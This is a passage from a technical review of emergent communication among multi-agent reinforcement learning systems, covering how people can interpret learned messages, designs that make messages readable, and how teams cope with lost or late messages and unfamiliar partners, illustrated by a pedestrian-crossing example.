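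Andreas and colleagues accept this kind of mismatch because they want people to form true beliefs about what a message means. They also prove that, if rewards run from 0 to 1, a listener who chooses the best action for its beliefs loses at most √(2D) by relying on the translation. For a distance of 0.021, that is about 0.2, or 2.2 points on the crossing's scale of −10 to +1. This is over four times what A's perfect bit is worth, so the bound would be too loose to be useful here, although the actual expected loss from driving on at 10% is only 0.1 points.

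The method did well in games about colours and pictures of birds, but less well in the driving game. The researchers obtained human phrases by recording nearly 400 games between pairs of online workers. They then tested whether a listener could use a translated message to tell which of two situations the speaker was in.

| Speaker's messages | Listener | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Agent, no translation | 85% |
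| Human | Model of a human, no translation | 77% |
| Learned, translated into English | Model of a human | 57% |
| Human, translated into the learned code | Agent | 61% |

The English translations scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The model of a human listener agreed with real people only 77% of the time. When agents played alongside recorded human drivers, 67% of games ended successfully with these translations and 64% with translations picked at random, so the success rate is a poor test of whether the translations are correct.

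Even a translation of agents' messages that fits every training example can be wrong. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that learned to pick out one of two photographs, such as a dog and a car. The agents communicated almost as well when researchers replaced the photographs with random visual noise, so they were probably using their symbols to compare shallow features of the two images, such as brightness, rather than to name objects.

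The record of what happened may also be incomplete. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) finds that an observer who can't see everything has to assume that the agents behave rationally. For instance, someone who sees A's bits and B's moves, but not the crossing, can work out that 1 means "clear" only by assuming that B responds correctly. The paper also finds that, even with the assumption of rationality, many optimal policies may fit the same data.

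### Searching messages for rules

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that looks for patterns in the sender's messages. An analyst first lists attributes of the situations, such as the shapes in a picture. The algorithm groups the messages by the value of one attribute and finds positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then combines positions that vary together and discards positions that have the same symbol in every group.

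Suppose A sends 7-2-4 or 7-2-9 when the crossing is occupied and 7-5-4 or 7-5-9 when it is clear. The first symbol never changes, so the algorithm discards it. The second is always 2 when the crossing is occupied and 5 when it is clear, which gives a rule. The third varies in both cases, so its meaning is unknown. It might distinguish children from adults, but the algorithm can't find that unless the analyst lists age as an attribute.

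Vanderplaetse and colleagues applied ASRD to a game in which a speaker describes a picture and a listener picks it out from several candidates. ASRD found 6 to 10 rules per speaker when the pictures were simple drawings of two shapes. In one set of speakers, only three of the ten positions in a message varied, and one rule linked a symbol in the last position to two filled squares. ASRD found no rule for how the shapes were arranged, and the researchers concluded that no message conveyed the arrangement.

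That conclusion is too strong. A sender might use 2 for "side by side" and 5 for "stacked" when the shapes are squares, and the reverse when they are circles. Each arrangement group would then contain both symbols, so the algorithm would find no constant position for arrangement alone, but a listener that knew the shape could still recover the arrangement. As in the lane example, grouping different situations together hides a real dependence.

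On photographs, the listeners chose correctly about 95% of the time, but the structure of the messages was almost unrelated to the listed attributes. ASRD still found 12 to 25 rules per speaker. One rule linked a whole sequence of symbols to skateboarding. The sequence could mean skateboarding, but it could equally mean concrete, a crouching figure or something else those photographs share. Because the messages had so little relation to the attributes overall, a rule like this needs testing on new pictures where these features appear separately.

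For safety, a more serious problem is that the researchers removed rare messages from the drawings data. When a speaker used several messages for the same combination of shapes and arrangement, they dropped any that made up less than 15% of the total. This removes noise, but in a vehicle's log it could also remove a rare warning. ASRD also examines only the sender, so its rules show signalling but can't show that any agent listens.

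A correct dictionary may also apply to only one training run. Chauhan and Bera trained a program to work out from the drone's two-bit messages which of four sectors held the goal. It was right 53.5% of the time on the run it was trained on, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. On messages from other runs it was right 27.1% of the time, or 41.6% after they matched up the symbols as closely as possible. Engineers who retrain a team would therefore have to check its dictionary again. Even within one run, the sector was only part of the meaning, because the messages carried about as much information about which way the ground vehicle should steer.

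### Explanation tools and collision avoidance

Meli, Morasso and colleagues, in *What are you saying?*, tried two general-purpose explanation tools on three simulated robots that had to reach three targets without colliding. Each robot could see the targets and the other robots, and sent a learned message of two real numbers.

The first tool, integrated gradients, estimates how much each input contributed to a network's output. It starts from a neutral input x′, moves in small steps to the actual input x, and averages how sensitive the output f is to each input along the way:

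IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the one robot reported, the messages made no notable contribution to its actions, which depended mainly on its own speed and the position of one target.

The second tool, causal discovery, analyses a log of the robots running. It looks for variables that still predict each other after accounting for other variables, and uses the time order to help decide the direction of influence. This time messages did appear to matter, because the algorithm inferred links between different robots' messages, and from the messages of two robots to each other's position and speed. Those two robots were heading for neighbouring targets, and Meli and colleagues conclude that the pair had learned to communicate to avoid a collision.

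The two findings are hard to reconcile. A message can change a robot's position only by changing what some robot does, so if messages steered these two robots, they should have affected the actions of at least one of them. Integrated gradients may have missed a small or occasional effect, or the effect may have been in a robot whose results the researchers don't report. Alternatively, the causal links may be wrong.

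The algorithm assumes that the log includes every common cause, and a missing one can produce a false link. Suppose two cars, A and B, slow down on a wet patch of road, and A's message changes slightly before B slows down because A reaches the patch first. If the log doesn't record the wet patch, A's message will seem to make B slow down.

The researchers could test the collision-avoidance explanation by running the simulation twice from the same starting point, changing only one robot's message in the second run, and checking whether the other robot takes a different path. They report no such test, so the explanation remains a guess.

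Wolff and colleagues combined an intervention with a guess about meaning. They suspected that the messages in their Pong game conveyed which agent was higher on the screen. They trained a classifier to predict this from the messages alone, using only moments when the receiver was sensitive to them, and it was right about 70% of the time. The messages therefore carried some of this information when they affected the receiver, but the receiver might still have been responding to something related, such as which ball the sender was about to catch. To tell these apart, a tester would need to swap messages in situations where the higher agent was going for the lower ball, and see which meaning predicted the receiver's next move.

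## Messages designed for people to read

Researchers can constrain training so that agents' messages are readable, rather than deciphering them after training. They have done this by teaching agents English words, limiting which parts of an observation can enter a message, and giving similar meanings similar symbols.

A message can be easy to read without showing what the sender observed or how the receiver uses it. Suppose car A sends car B the word "clear". Anyone can understand the word, but it matches what A observed only if A sends it when the crossing is clear. A car that sent "clear" on every approach would look just as readable. B uses the word as a person would only if it drives on because of "clear" and would have braked on "occupied". If A's messages are accurate but B ignores them, the log correctly records the state of the crossing but does not help explain why B braked. The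 listening tests described earlier show whether B reacts to a message at all, but a tester also has to check that B reacts in the way the word suggests.

Some claims that a protocol is readable rest only on how regular its messages look. In *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, Bhardwaj (2025) trained a speaker to describe six shapes in two colours with six letters. The speaker used b, d and e for red and a, c and f for blue, so a red square was "d" and a blue one "f". Bhardwaj calls the protocols human-understandable but reports no test with people. A reader would need the table of meanings to know that "ca" is a blue cross.

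### Teaching agents a small language

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents a vocabulary before training. In a predator-prey game, the language has words for the prey and for positions such as "North" and "Center". A hand-written program, which they call an oracle, turns any observation into a description such as "Prey West". The agents then learn several things at once:

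- To act, from the team's reward.
- To produce the oracle's description of what they see. The loss is −Σ log p(tₖ | o, earlier words), where tₖ is the k-th correct word and o is the observation. If the network gives "Prey" a probability of 0.9 and "West" 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80, and it falls to zero as both approach 1.
- To interpret descriptions. One network turns observations into vectors and another does the same for descriptions. Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart.

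The total loss is a weighted sum of these parts, and the weights change during training so that no part improves faster than the others. In operation, the agents write their own messages without the oracle.

Across five tasks with seven training runs each, these agents outperformed teams that did not communicate and three kinds of team that invented their own messages. Their messages averaged 1.19 words, while the invented messages each contained two or four real numbers.

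The comparison is less even than it looks, because the designers wrote a language that covers only what matters for the task. They in effect told their agents that prey positions are worth reporting, which most of the other teams had to learn. The agents also have no words for anything the designers didn't think of, as with an engineered protocol.

Toquebiau and colleagues also trained agents on the language but never let them send messages. These agents still outperformed silent agents that had no language training. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the labels, which help each agent make sense of its own observations even when no messages are sent.

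To test agents with new partners, the researchers mixed teams of four from up to four separate training runs and played 25,000 episodes with each mix. The language-trained agents did moderately worse with new partners but kept the highest success rate. Another system used lists of numbers trained to resemble the vectors of English descriptions, and its performance dropped about as much as that of the systems with unconstrained codes. Resembling English by that measure was not enough for agents from different runs to understand each other. The language-trained agents had also all learned from the same oracle, an advantage that two rival carmakers might lack.

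Toquebiau and colleagues also report better interaction with people, but no people took part. Instead, they inserted direction words into the channel by hand and measured how the agents' action probabilities changed. The agents mostly became more likely to move towards the announced prey. The effect of "Prey West" was less clear, because these agents already tended to go left. The test covers only four directions and one trained team, but it is still valuable evidence because it directly checks whether a receiver uses a word as a reader would.

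### Borrowing phrases from a language model

Writing an oracle becomes difficult when a task is complicated. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, had agents powered by GPT-4 play the same games and recorded between 1,362 and 1,874 situations per game, with the message sent in each. Software converts every recorded message into a vector r of 256 numbers. The trained agents send 32-bit symbols, a small network converts each symbol into a vector m of the same length, and training adds the penalty

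1 − cos(m, r),

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. To read a message, an engineer looks up the recorded phrase with the closest vector. One cluster of messages came out as "moving right from (B, 3)", which was where the agents were.

In the version of predator-prey where agents see only their own cell, the average similarity to GPT-4's messages was 0.87. The BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65. Without the language penalty, the two scores fell to 0.06 and 0.04.

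This lookup returns an ordinary English phrase for every message, even when the message means nothing of the kind. In another experiment, Du and colleagues varied the share of training situations for which they supplied recorded phrases. Similarity was 0.83 when the phrases covered every situation, 0.43 when they covered half, and 0.25 when they covered a quarter. They take this as evidence that the meanings generalise to new situations, but such a steep drop suggests the opposite. A person watching the display would see equally fluent phrases in all three cases. A safer display would also show the similarity, and withhold the phrase when the match is poor.

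GPT-4 also stood in for people in the tests of mixed teams. Two trained agents and one GPT-4 agent took 14.2 steps on average to finish the game described above. Teams of only trained agents took 7.6, teams of only GPT-4 agents took 11.5, and a GPT-4 agent with two silent partners took 20.2, about the limit for an episode. The messages clearly helped, but mixed teams still did worse than teams of either kind alone. The tests did not measure how well a tired or hurried person would do in a mixed team.

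People may also want to write to the agents in their own words. Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that fixed templates break easily and that running a large language model at every step causes delays. They trained a smaller encoder on messages written by language-model agents to compress free-form text into a few numbers that a trained policy can use. Communication improved performance in both of their test environments. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that language training also made a team avoid marked hazards more often and respond better to an operator's corrections, although this result concerns orders to the team, not messages between its members.

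### Showing only the subject of a message

*Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication via Information Gating* (2025) leaves messages in the agents' own code but shows people what each message is about. A text-to-mask model links terms to parts of an observation. At the crossing, "pedestrian" might select the numbers in A's input that give a pedestrian's position and speed. A learns which parts to pass to the channel and blocks the rest. An engineer can then see that a message drew on the pedestrian data and not, say, the traffic-light data.

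A reader can use the mask to rule out some of what a message might contain, because information that the mask blocks can't get into the message unless it can be inferred from something else A lets through. But the mask doesn't show whether the message means "stop" or "go". The choice of mask could also become a signal. If A opened the pedestrian part only when somebody was on the crossing, B could learn to brake whenever that part arrived, whatever numbers it contained. A person who knew only that the message was about pedestrians wouldn't know that B was being warned by when the part was sent.

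### Tokens arranged by meaning

Most discrete codes use one-hot vectors, in which each symbol is a list of zeros with a single 1. Every pair of symbols is equally far apart, so nothing about a symbol hints at its meaning. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, replaced them with prototypes, which are tokens whose positions training can move. The sender scores its options, picks one, and transmits the matching row of a learned table T:

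t = d × T

Here d is the one-hot vector for the chosen option. The Gumbel-softmax method lets gradients pass through this discrete choice. This resembles the codebooks described earlier, except that the network picks a token by score rather than distance.

For example, suppose training puts "pedestrian at left kerb" at (0.9, 0.1), "pedestrian at right kerb" at (0.8, 0.2) and "clear" at (0.1, 0.9). The two warnings are 0.14 apart, and each is at least 0.99 from "clear". If noise garbles one warning, B will probably mistake it for the other and still brake. With one-hot symbols, all three messages are 1.41 apart, so B is as likely to mistake a garbled warning for "clear" as for the other warning.

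In a game with nine landmarks and a noisy channel, the median reward was −100 with prototypes and −132 with one-hot symbols (closer to zero is better). Without noise the two were almost equal, at −65 and −66.

Tucker and colleagues also tested three landmarks that were the target 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Prototypes again did better overall, but training made the tokens for the two common landmarks more resistant to noise than the token for the rare one. The one-hot listener always went to a point between the two common landmarks. Either design could communicate a rare warning poorly, much as an information bottleneck does.

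### Two experiments with people

Tucker and colleagues found that people could use unlabelled prototypes to pick out a target image, and did better with them than with one-hot symbols. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) then put people into teams with trained agents in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*. For the first experiment, they recruited 106 people online and kept the 76 who finished and passed an attention check.

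Each participant played 20 rounds as a lost child and 20 as the parent searching for it, with an agent in the other role. The child sends one token to tell the parent where it is, and the parent has 20 steps to reach the child. The tokens appeared as numbered buttons on a panel, and participants had to learn their meanings by trial and error. When playing the child, they watched a replay of where the agent went.

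Half the participants used prototypes. The agents had divided a 9 by 9 grid into patches and given each patch a token, and tokens for nearby patches tended to be close together on the panel. For the other participants, the researchers shuffled one-hot symbols across the same layout of buttons, so a button's position gave no clue to its meaning.

| Participant's role | Average steps, prototypes | Average steps, one-hot |
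|---|---|---|
| Child (sends the token) | 13.09 | 14.54 |
| Parent (reads the token) | about 12.4 | about 12.7 |

The parent's figures are calculated from the child's figures and the overall averages, 12.74 and 13.64, which the paper reports. The difference was significant when the person sent the token but not when the person read it. Karten and colleagues suggest that people who misread a token keep exploring, which limits the effect of the mistake. Prototypes helped people write to the agents but made no clear difference to how well people read the agents' messages. An engineer or a driver would mostly need to read them.

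Participants also chose faster as the rounds went on, and when sending they sped up more with prototypes. But teams did not measurably take fewer steps with practice, so the evidence that people learned the language is their faster choices. Participants also lacked the most obvious aid, labels on the buttons, although Karten and colleagues had already mapped which patch each token referred to. A real display could label them "top left" and so on, whichever kind of token the agents used.

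The second experiment examined how often agents should send messages. Karten and colleagues recruited 142 people and kept 126. Each drove one car through a junction with five to nine agent-driven cars they could not see, choosing at every time step whether to go or brake. The agents had learned to send messages in at most 100%, 50% or 30% of time steps. Software translated the message tokens for participants into warning triangles on the cells where another car might be.

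| Message budget | Crossed without a collision | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| 50% | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| 30% | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

Fewer messages were associated with fewer collisions. People reacted fastest at the middle budget, which Karten and colleagues take as a sign of lower mental workload. They suggest that constant messages overload people and that messages that come too rarely are hard to remember.

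This result is less certain than it looks from the statistics. The tests treat 2,408 rounds as independent, but each person contributed up to 20 of them, and a careless driver will crash repeatedly. The reported p-value of 0.026 for success would probably be higher in an analysis by participant. Even in the best condition, one round in five failed. Reaction time is also an indirect measure of workload, since people may answer quickly because the choice is easy or because they have stopped thinking about it.

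### Does readability cost performance?

*Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication via Information Gating* argues that forcing agents to use human-like language can impede learning or performance. The measurements point both ways.

| Test | More readable version | Less readable version |
|---|---|---|
| Karten and colleagues: medium junction, success | 95.9% (prototypes) | 99.7% (real numbers) |
| Karten and colleagues: larger predator-prey game, reward | 7.13 (prototypes) | 7.64 (real numbers) |
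| Tucker and colleagues: landmarks in random places, reward | −113.6 (prototypes) | −97.8 (real numbers) |
| Du and colleagues: predator-prey without vision, steps (fewer is better) | 9.13 (with language penalty) | 10.87 (without it) |

The first three rows show how much performance agents lose when their messages are limited to a short list of symbols, before anyone adds words. Karten and colleagues describe the success rates as similar, but at the medium junction failures rose from 0.3% to 4.1% of episodes, nearly 14 times as many. In an easier version, agents succeeded 99.3% of the time with either code. These figures come from only three training runs.

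In the last row, both versions send discrete symbols, and the one with language training did better. As with the agents that learned descriptions but never sent them, the labels probably gave the agents extra information during training. But too much weight on language can hurt. In the same paper, raising the weight on the language penalty from 0.5 to 1 lengthened the game from 9.62 to 10.21 steps. In a more complicated bomb-disposal game, the higher weight seemed to help slightly, though by less than the reported margins of error.

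Toquebiau and colleagues report a clearer case of English-like messages harming performance. In a task where two agents must find two landmarks of the same colour, agents whose messages were lists of numbers that had to resemble English descriptions did about as badly as agents that couldn't communicate, while agents with unconstrained messages nearly matched the best result. On most of the other tasks, the English-like messages worked better than the unconstrained ones.

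An older experiment found that teaching agents to use human words did not hurt their performance. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), a sender tells a receiver which image to pick. The researchers also trained the sender to give objects their conventional names. The agents still reached full coordination, and many of their symbols now matched names that people use. In that game, though, the receiver needs little more than an object's name to pick the right image.

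Requiring readable messages therefore seems to hurt performance mainly when the designers' words miss distinctions that the task depends on. None of these experiments fully isolates this effect. A fair test would give two teams the same labels in training and the same number of bits, then let one of them depart from the words. For a safety-critical system, experimenters would also have to report rare failures separately.

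### Text or internal vectors between language models

Agents built on language models face a similar choice between exchanging text and passing each other their internal vectors, which is called latent communication. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 such works, estimates that a text token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while one internal vector has room for over 40,000. Skipping the text can also save time. But the receiver may not use what the vectors contain. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) finds that their content matters greatly when the sender has private information the receiver needs, and has little or no detectable effect otherwise. Liu prefers text wherever people have to oversee the agents and, for strict auditing, suggests a hybrid that sends a short readable statement with the vectors and links the two cryptographically. Even with a hybrid, someone who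 read only the text could miss much of the exchange. In *HyLaT* (2026), where agents exchange both text and vectors, the vectors an agent produced in the second round drew mainly on the other agent's vectors, although this finding comes from attention weights, which are only suggestive.

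## Tests with lost, late and false messages and unfamiliar partners

Most of the experiments so far used simulators that deliver every message on time and unaltered, to partners from the same training run. In the crossing example, two codes that perform equally well in such a simulator perform differently when a single bit is lost.

Suppose the radio link loses a share p of A's messages, and B's network reads a 0 whenever nothing arrives. If 0 means "clear", losing a "clear" message changes nothing, but losing a warning makes B drive on while someone is on the crossing, so the expected score is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × p × 10, or 0.5 − 5p. If 0 means "pedestrian", losing a warning changes nothing, and losing a "clear" message only makes B brake unnecessarily, so the expected score is 0.5(1 − p).

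| Share of messages lost | Score if 0 means "clear" | Score if 0 means "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 90% | −4 | 0.05 |

When more than 10% of messages are lost, the first code does worse than always braking, but the second never does. Both codes earn exactly 0.5 on a perfect channel, so training there favors neither, and the networks' starting weights determine which one the cars learn.

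The obvious remedy is to give B a separate input for "nothing arrived". Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* that packets in practical digital systems carry an error-detecting code, and receivers discard any packet that fails the check. A message therefore arrives intact or not at all. With the separate input, B can detect when no message has arrived, and at this crossing it should then brake, whichever code A uses.

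This works only if A sends something at every step, since otherwise B can't tell a lost message from silence. It also depends on how common pedestrians are. At a quiet crossing, where B drives on by default, B would learn to keep driving when its radio fails.

*Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) reports an experiment in which 25% of messages were lost and the listener received all zeros instead. The agents trained under these conditions and still learned to do the task well. The paper suggests that because a listener can observe its own velocity, it may keep moving towards its current target when no message arrives. This works in a navigation game but would be unsafe at a pedestrian crossing.

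### Losing nine messages in ten

In an unusually large test, Hu and colleagues trained one team on a perfect channel for each of five StarCraft scenarios, froze its networks, and then randomly dropped 90% of the packets on every link between two agents. At that loss rate, an agent in a team of five receives nothing from its four teammates at about two-thirds of steps (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Each team played the same 1,000 episodes under every condition.

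| Scenario | Perfect channel | Lost messages ignored | Last message reused | Herald | No messages at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight identical units (8m) | 81.8% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| Five units of two kinds (2s3z) | 80.8% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 79.3% | 50.6% |
| Three against three (3s_vs_3z) | 93.0% | 81.4% | 74.0% | 91.6% | 70.9% |
| Five against six (5m_vs_6m) | 39.3% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 30.1% | 2.5% |
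| Six units (corridor) | 57.9% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 52.5% | 6.1% |

The same rate of message loss did much more damage in one scenario than in another. When agents left out the missing messages, the share of battles won fell from 39.3% to 8.8% in the five-against-six scenario, but only from 81.8% to 74.3% in the scenario with eight identical units. An engineer who tested only the second scenario could not have predicted the size of the drop in the first.

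When a message was lost, reusing the teammate's last one was on average worse than ignoring the gap, though it helped slightly in two scenarios. In the five-against-six battles, it was even worse than having no messages. At a loss rate p of 90%, a run of missing messages lasts 1/(1 − p) = 10 steps on average, and by then the old message is often out of date.

Herald, the system that Hu and colleagues propose, fills the gaps with predictions. Each agent runs its own copy, which works in four steps:

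1. It records, for each teammate, the message received or a placeholder for a missing one, and how many steps have passed since the last message got through.
2. A network with a memory (the tracker) combines these records into a running summary of what the team is doing.
3. A second network uses the summary, and any messages that did arrive, to predict each missing message. It also outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1.
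4. The agent's existing network receives the real messages unchanged and the predicted ones in place of the missing ones, with less weight on predictions that have low confidence.

The existing network weights messages by attention, much as TarMAC does, and Herald multiplies a predicted message's weight by c before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. For example, if a real message and a predicted one match the receiver's query equally well and c is 0.25, the real message gets a weight of 0.8 and the predicted one 0.2.

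To train Herald, the researchers first recorded 240 episodes on a perfect channel, deleted messages from the recordings and trained the networks to restore them. They also trained the confidence to be high when the restored message was close to the original. But a team that acts on slightly wrong predictions gets into situations that the recordings don't contain, so the researchers ran the team for another 240 episodes with Herald switched on and messages being lost in real time. They then continued training on a mixture of both sets. Without this second stage, the win rate in the corridor scenario was about 5 points lower.

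Herald recovered 92.1% of the win rate on a perfect channel, an average of five ratios that ranged from 98% in the three-against-three scenario to 77% in the five-against-six one. Ignoring lost messages recovered 60.1%, and the best rival prediction method recovered 76.7%. The comparison may be a little unfair to the rival methods, which were designed to train with the team, because Hu and colleagues attached them to a frozen one. Hu and colleagues also tried a short period of joint training, which reduced win rates to 1% or less.

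Bad predictions can do more damage than missing messages. The teams had a network from training that could guess a teammate's internal state. In four of the five scenarios, teams that used its guesses in place of missing messages won less often than teams with no communication at all.

Hu and colleagues also varied the loss rate in the corridor scenario from 60% to 97.5%. Herald's win rate fell much more slowly than those of the simpler methods, including at loss rates it had not trained on. It also coped with bursts of losses that made the average gap 1.43 times longer. This is still a fairly mild test, because a tunnel or a lorry parked between two cars could block all of an agent's links at once for much longer, whereas the main experiments treat each link's losses as independent. The published margins of error cover only chance variation between episodes for one trained team per scenario,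 so a second training run might give different results.

Herald works because much of a teammate's next message can be predicted from its earlier ones. A unit that was retreating a moment ago is probably still retreating. But A's earlier messages do not predict a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. If A's message about the pedestrian is lost, the prediction will most likely be "clear". That prediction might have low confidence, but then B's network gives it little weight and B does whatever it does by default. A win rate over 1,000 battles can't show how a team handles a rare event like this.

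### Training with loss

Unlike Herald, which leaves the team's policies unchanged, another approach trains the team with message loss from the start. Kim, Cho and Sung (2019), in *Message-Dropout*, randomly removed other agents' messages during training. They found that this made agents more robust to communication errors and, with a suitable dropout rate, sped up learning.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) measures the effect in several small simulated tasks. The table gives average rewards in a pursuit game. In the last column, the channel loses so many messages that the paper describes it as close to no communication.

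| Training | Perfect channel | Heavy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect channel | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| 20% of messages dropped | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| 80% of messages dropped | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| The paper's own method, 20% dropped | 134.7 | 138.0 |

The team trained with a fifth of its messages dropped may simply not be using them, since it scores almost the same with and without messages, even though the training seems to have solved the problem of lost messages. The paper's own method, which rewards agents for responding to messages that arrive and penalises them for responding to lossy ones, even does slightly better when most messages disappear. The content of the messages is therefore probably not what makes this method so much better in this game.

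Another row of results supports this suspicion. The paper describes one baseline as working without communication, so it should score the same on every channel. Its score instead rises from 5.2 on the perfect channel to 71.2 under heavy loss. Perhaps the researchers trained these agents without messages but sent them messages in the test, which would confuse the agents until the channel lost enough of the messages. In that case, a team that never learned to communicate does as well under heavy loss as the teams trained with dropout.

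The best dropout rate also depends on the task. In a game with an adversary, heavy message loss cut the reward of the team trained with 20% dropout from −6.8 to −27.3, while the team trained with 80% dropout stayed at about −6.7. In a third game, training with 80% dropout lowered the reward on a perfect channel from 51.0 to 38.0. These figures are all rough, because the standard deviations in the pursuit game and the third game are about as large as the averages or larger.

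Training agents on the kind of message loss they will face helped more than training them with generic dropout. In one task, the average reward rose from 73.8 to 107.5 when the training channel matched the test channel. Engineers therefore have good reason to measure the real radio link before training.

Simulated loss does not guarantee the safe code at the crossing, either. Suppose the cars train with 5% loss and happen to start with 0 for "clear". They earn 0.25 on average, and neither car can improve on that by changing only its own behaviour, so training may well leave them there. B would then drive on with a pedestrian present in one of every forty approaches. With 20% loss, there is a one-in-six chance that someone is on the crossing when B receives a 0, above the 1/11 at which B should brake. B would learn to brake after either symbol, and the dangerous code would disappear. Training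 with more loss than the real link has might therefore be safer than matching it, at least when the reward reflects the harm.

Prediction and dropout can be combined. In MARO, one of the methods that Hu and colleagues compared with Herald, each agent predicts the observations it is missing. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced MARO, reports that it performed worse when agents communicated little, probably because they had never had to rely almost entirely on predictions. Training with a random level of dropout, from 0 to 100%, considerably improved performance in these conditions. The researchers still recommend tuning the use of dropout for each task.

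Training a standard predictor also gives every moment equal weight. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) instead weights MARO's training by how much each moment matters to the reward, and reports that this maintained performance, particularly when fewer than 40% of messages got through. This is a sensible direction for safety-critical systems, provided that the reward gives enough weight to rare dangers.

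### Late messages

A late message can be worse than a missing one, because it looks like good information. Suppose an empty crossing has a 2% chance of becoming occupied at each step, and A's "clear" reaches B three steps late. The chance that someone has stepped out since A sent it is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. Driving on has an expected score of 1 − 11 × 0.059 = 0.35, so B should still follow the message. If the message is five steps late, the chance is 9.6% and the expected score is −0.06, so B should ignore it.

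Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, measure this by comparing a late message with no message and with the same message on time. In the three-step example, the gain over no message is 0.35. With an up-to-date message, B would drive on in the 94.1% of cases where the crossing was still clear and brake in the rest, for a score of 0.94, so the delay lowers the score by 0.59. Gao and colleagues use the measure to train agents to choose partners, send messages that anticipate the future, and combine late messages. Their agents outscored the other communication methods on average across the random delays they tested, and stayed competitive when there was no delay. All the delays had an upper limit, which delays in a real network may exceed.

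A simpler approach is to vary the timing during training. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes drawing the delay, its variability and the loss rate at random in each episode, so that the policy has to work across the whole range:

maximise E[J(π, φ)], with φ drawn from p(φ)

φ is one set of channel conditions, p(φ) is the range the designer chooses, and J is the total reward of policy π under those conditions. The policy needs no explicit model of delay. But the objective is an average, so a policy can score well while failing badly under rare conditions, such as when the network is most congested.

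B can determine how old a message is only if it has the time A sent it. Engineered messages commonly carry a time stamp, and designers could easily add one to learned messages too.

### Partners from another training run

Theory predicts that separately trained teams will often settle on incompatible codes, because the number of equally good codes grows so fast with the number of symbols. The direct test is cross-play, in which researchers pair agents that have never trained together. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) gives the formula for two teams:

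XP = ½ [J(sender 1, receiver 2) + J(sender 2, receiver 1)]

At the original crossing, the cross-play score (XP) averages −2.25 if the two teams are equally likely to have the same code or opposite ones. The score with a familiar partner is 0.5 in every case, so it doesn't show how agents will perform with an unfamiliar one.

Agents also do poorly with unfamiliar partners on larger tasks. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) paired agents trained with different methods and from different random starting points in Predator-Prey and a goal-finding task. The researchers expected severe drops in performance. Pairs trained with two different methods, as cars from rival makers would be, did particularly badly. The paper's own method did best with unfamiliar partners, but the researchers still call the results far from optimal.

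Cope and Schoots trained agents to agree on a code when they meet. Their game has a teacher, a student, three possible observations and five symbols. At each of the first three steps, both agents see the same observation and the teacher sends a symbol, so the student can learn what the symbols mean. Then only the teacher sees one of the three observations. It sends one more symbol, and the student has to name what the teacher saw.

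Ordinary training produced agents that always succeeded with their own partner but were right only 39% of the time with strangers, when guessing would give 33%. They had memorised a fixed code and ignored the lesson. Cope and Schoots tried two ways to prevent this:

- Channel permutation shuffles the symbols at the start of each training episode and keeps the same shuffle until the end. Accuracy with strangers rose to 96%.
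- Message mutation sometimes replaces the teacher's symbol with a random one during training. With a 30% chance of replacement, accuracy with strangers rose to 98%. With 100% it was only 49%, because the teacher never had to learn to produce a usable code.

Training with permutation took longer. It also taught only the student to adapt, because the teachers could keep using one fixed code and the shuffle changed it for them. With mutation, the teacher has to notice that the student received a different symbol and use that symbol afterwards.

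The result depends heavily on the lesson. Without one, if a simulator randomly swapped 0 and 1 before each approach to the crossing, B could get no information from the bit and would learn to brake every time. That is at least safe, and probably the right way to treat a stranger's unexplained signals. To do better, A and B would need to see the same thing at the same time, such as a crossing further up the road, and have enough time to exchange a few symbols about it. A car that meets a stranger at a blind corner has neither the shared view nor the time. The experiment also had no lost messages. If some of the lesson's messages were lost, B could learn the wrong code.

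Permuting all the symbols is one form of a more general method from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), which discourages agents from relying on arbitrary labels. That paper also uses cross-play as an easy substitute for testing agents with people. Its method is applied to a card game in which actions already mean something. Coordination is harder when messages have no prior meaning. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) makes it feasible by adding two conditions, that some messages take more effort to send than others and that some meanings are more common than others. Agents trained separately can then arrive at the same code by giving the most common meaning the signal that takes the least effort.

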